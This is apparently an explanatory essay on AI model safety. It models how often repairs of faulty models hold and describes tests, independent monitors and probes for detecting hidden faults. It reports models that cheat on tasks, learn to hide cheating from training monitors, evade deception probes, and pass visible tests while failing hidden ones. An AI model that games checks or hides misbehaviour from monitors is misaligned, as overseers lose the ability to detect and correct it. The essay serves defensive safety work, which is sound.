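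*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training may well be the main reason. But detected cheating would also drop if models had become better at hiding it, so the result needs support from other kinds of evidence.

### When only some repairs hold

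The decision rule for prevention treats *d* as the chance that a developer both finds a defect and removes it. It helps to separate the two. Let *d* now be the chance of finding the defect, and let *s* be the share of apparent repairs that hold. The chance of really removing a defect is then *d* × *s*, and prevention pays for itself when

*c*ₚ < *r* × *p* × [*d* × *c*ᵣ + (1 − *d* × *s*) × *c*ₑ]

Every repair costs the developer *c*ᵣ, whether or not it works. The table uses the invented numbers from the rule's first example, with a repair cost of 1 unit and an escape cost of 1,000.

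| Share of repairs that hold | Most that prevention is worth if developers find 99% of defects | Most that prevention is worth if developers find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 55.1 |

If developers find 99% of defects and every repair holds, a preventive measure that costs 2 units costs more than it saves. If one repair in ten fails, the same measure is worth 11.0 units, more than five times its cost. Better detection can't make up for the failed repairs, since finding every defect would only reduce the measure's value to 10.1 units.

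Retraining a model until it passes can make *s* surprisingly low. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the test and a 70% chance of failing the test. One-third of the versions that pass will still be faulty, however many attempts the developer needs. Prevention is then worth about 34 units.

These calculations assume that a failed repair leaves all the harm in place, but many failed repairs still reduce it. With 99% detection and one failed repair in ten, prevention is worth 2.1 units instead of 11 if a hidden fault does only a tenth as much damage as an unrepaired one. However, hidden faults may go unnoticed for longer. Nobody has a reliable figure for *s* in commercial models, and it probably varies by fault. For example, the good conversations removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment, but Lu and colleagues' late task repairs did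 not carry over to new tasks.

### Checks that training has not shaped

Developers can raise *s* by keeping some tests out of training. In the retraining example, suppose a second test catches 80% of the faulty versions that pass the first. If the developer discards those versions, about 91% of those that pass both tests will be sound, up from 67%, and the value of prevention falls from about 34 units to 10. If the developer trains on the second test's results instead, the model may learn to pass that test too while still faulty.

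Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. Suppose a model secretly cheats on 10% of its tasks. A training monitor that catches 30% of the cheating will flag 3% of tasks, while an independent monitor that catches 90% will flag 9%. The gap suggests that the model has learned to hide its cheating. But if both monitors miss the same cheating, there will be no gap. The independent monitor should use different evidence, such as whether the code passes tests the model has never seen.

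Tests that resemble the training data check for conditional misalignment more directly. A developer could put ordinary questions into the format of each training set. If a model learned to cheat with software tools, the developer could give it new tasks that use those tools. Such tests would have exposed the fault in the models trained on insecure code, but they would have been less reliable for the Hitler answers, where apparently unrelated instructions could also act as cues. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone can check every possible cue, and suggest also using tools that look for unintended behaviour caused by the structure of the training data.

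Measurements of a model's internal activity might detect a fault even without the cue that reveals it, but training can distort these measurements too. Hochberg analysed 266 published training runs in which models wrote code and received a penalty when a probe gave a high score. The probe was a small program that looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Hochberg looked for models that passed the tests they could see much more often than the full set, which included hidden tests.

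By the end, 119 of the models had low probe scores, but 75 of those had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the two pass rates. Hochberg then used the probe on the original model's internal activity as it processed the trained model's answers. This flagged 52 of the 119, including 42 with such a gap. Of the 67 models that passed both checks, 33 still had a gap that only the hidden coding tests revealed.

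The same runs also show that penalties can reduce cheating, even though some models learn to evade the probe. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 models trained without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 trained with the strongest one. Editing the weights directly has not proved safer, since Nadaf's edited models became misaligned again after a small push.

Some faults may still appear only in real use. Ofria eventually contained his self-copying programs by tracking how fast each family copied itself, instead of relying on a separate test. Hochberg similarly recommends continuing to monitor AI models after release, with outside auditors who have more access than they usually get today.
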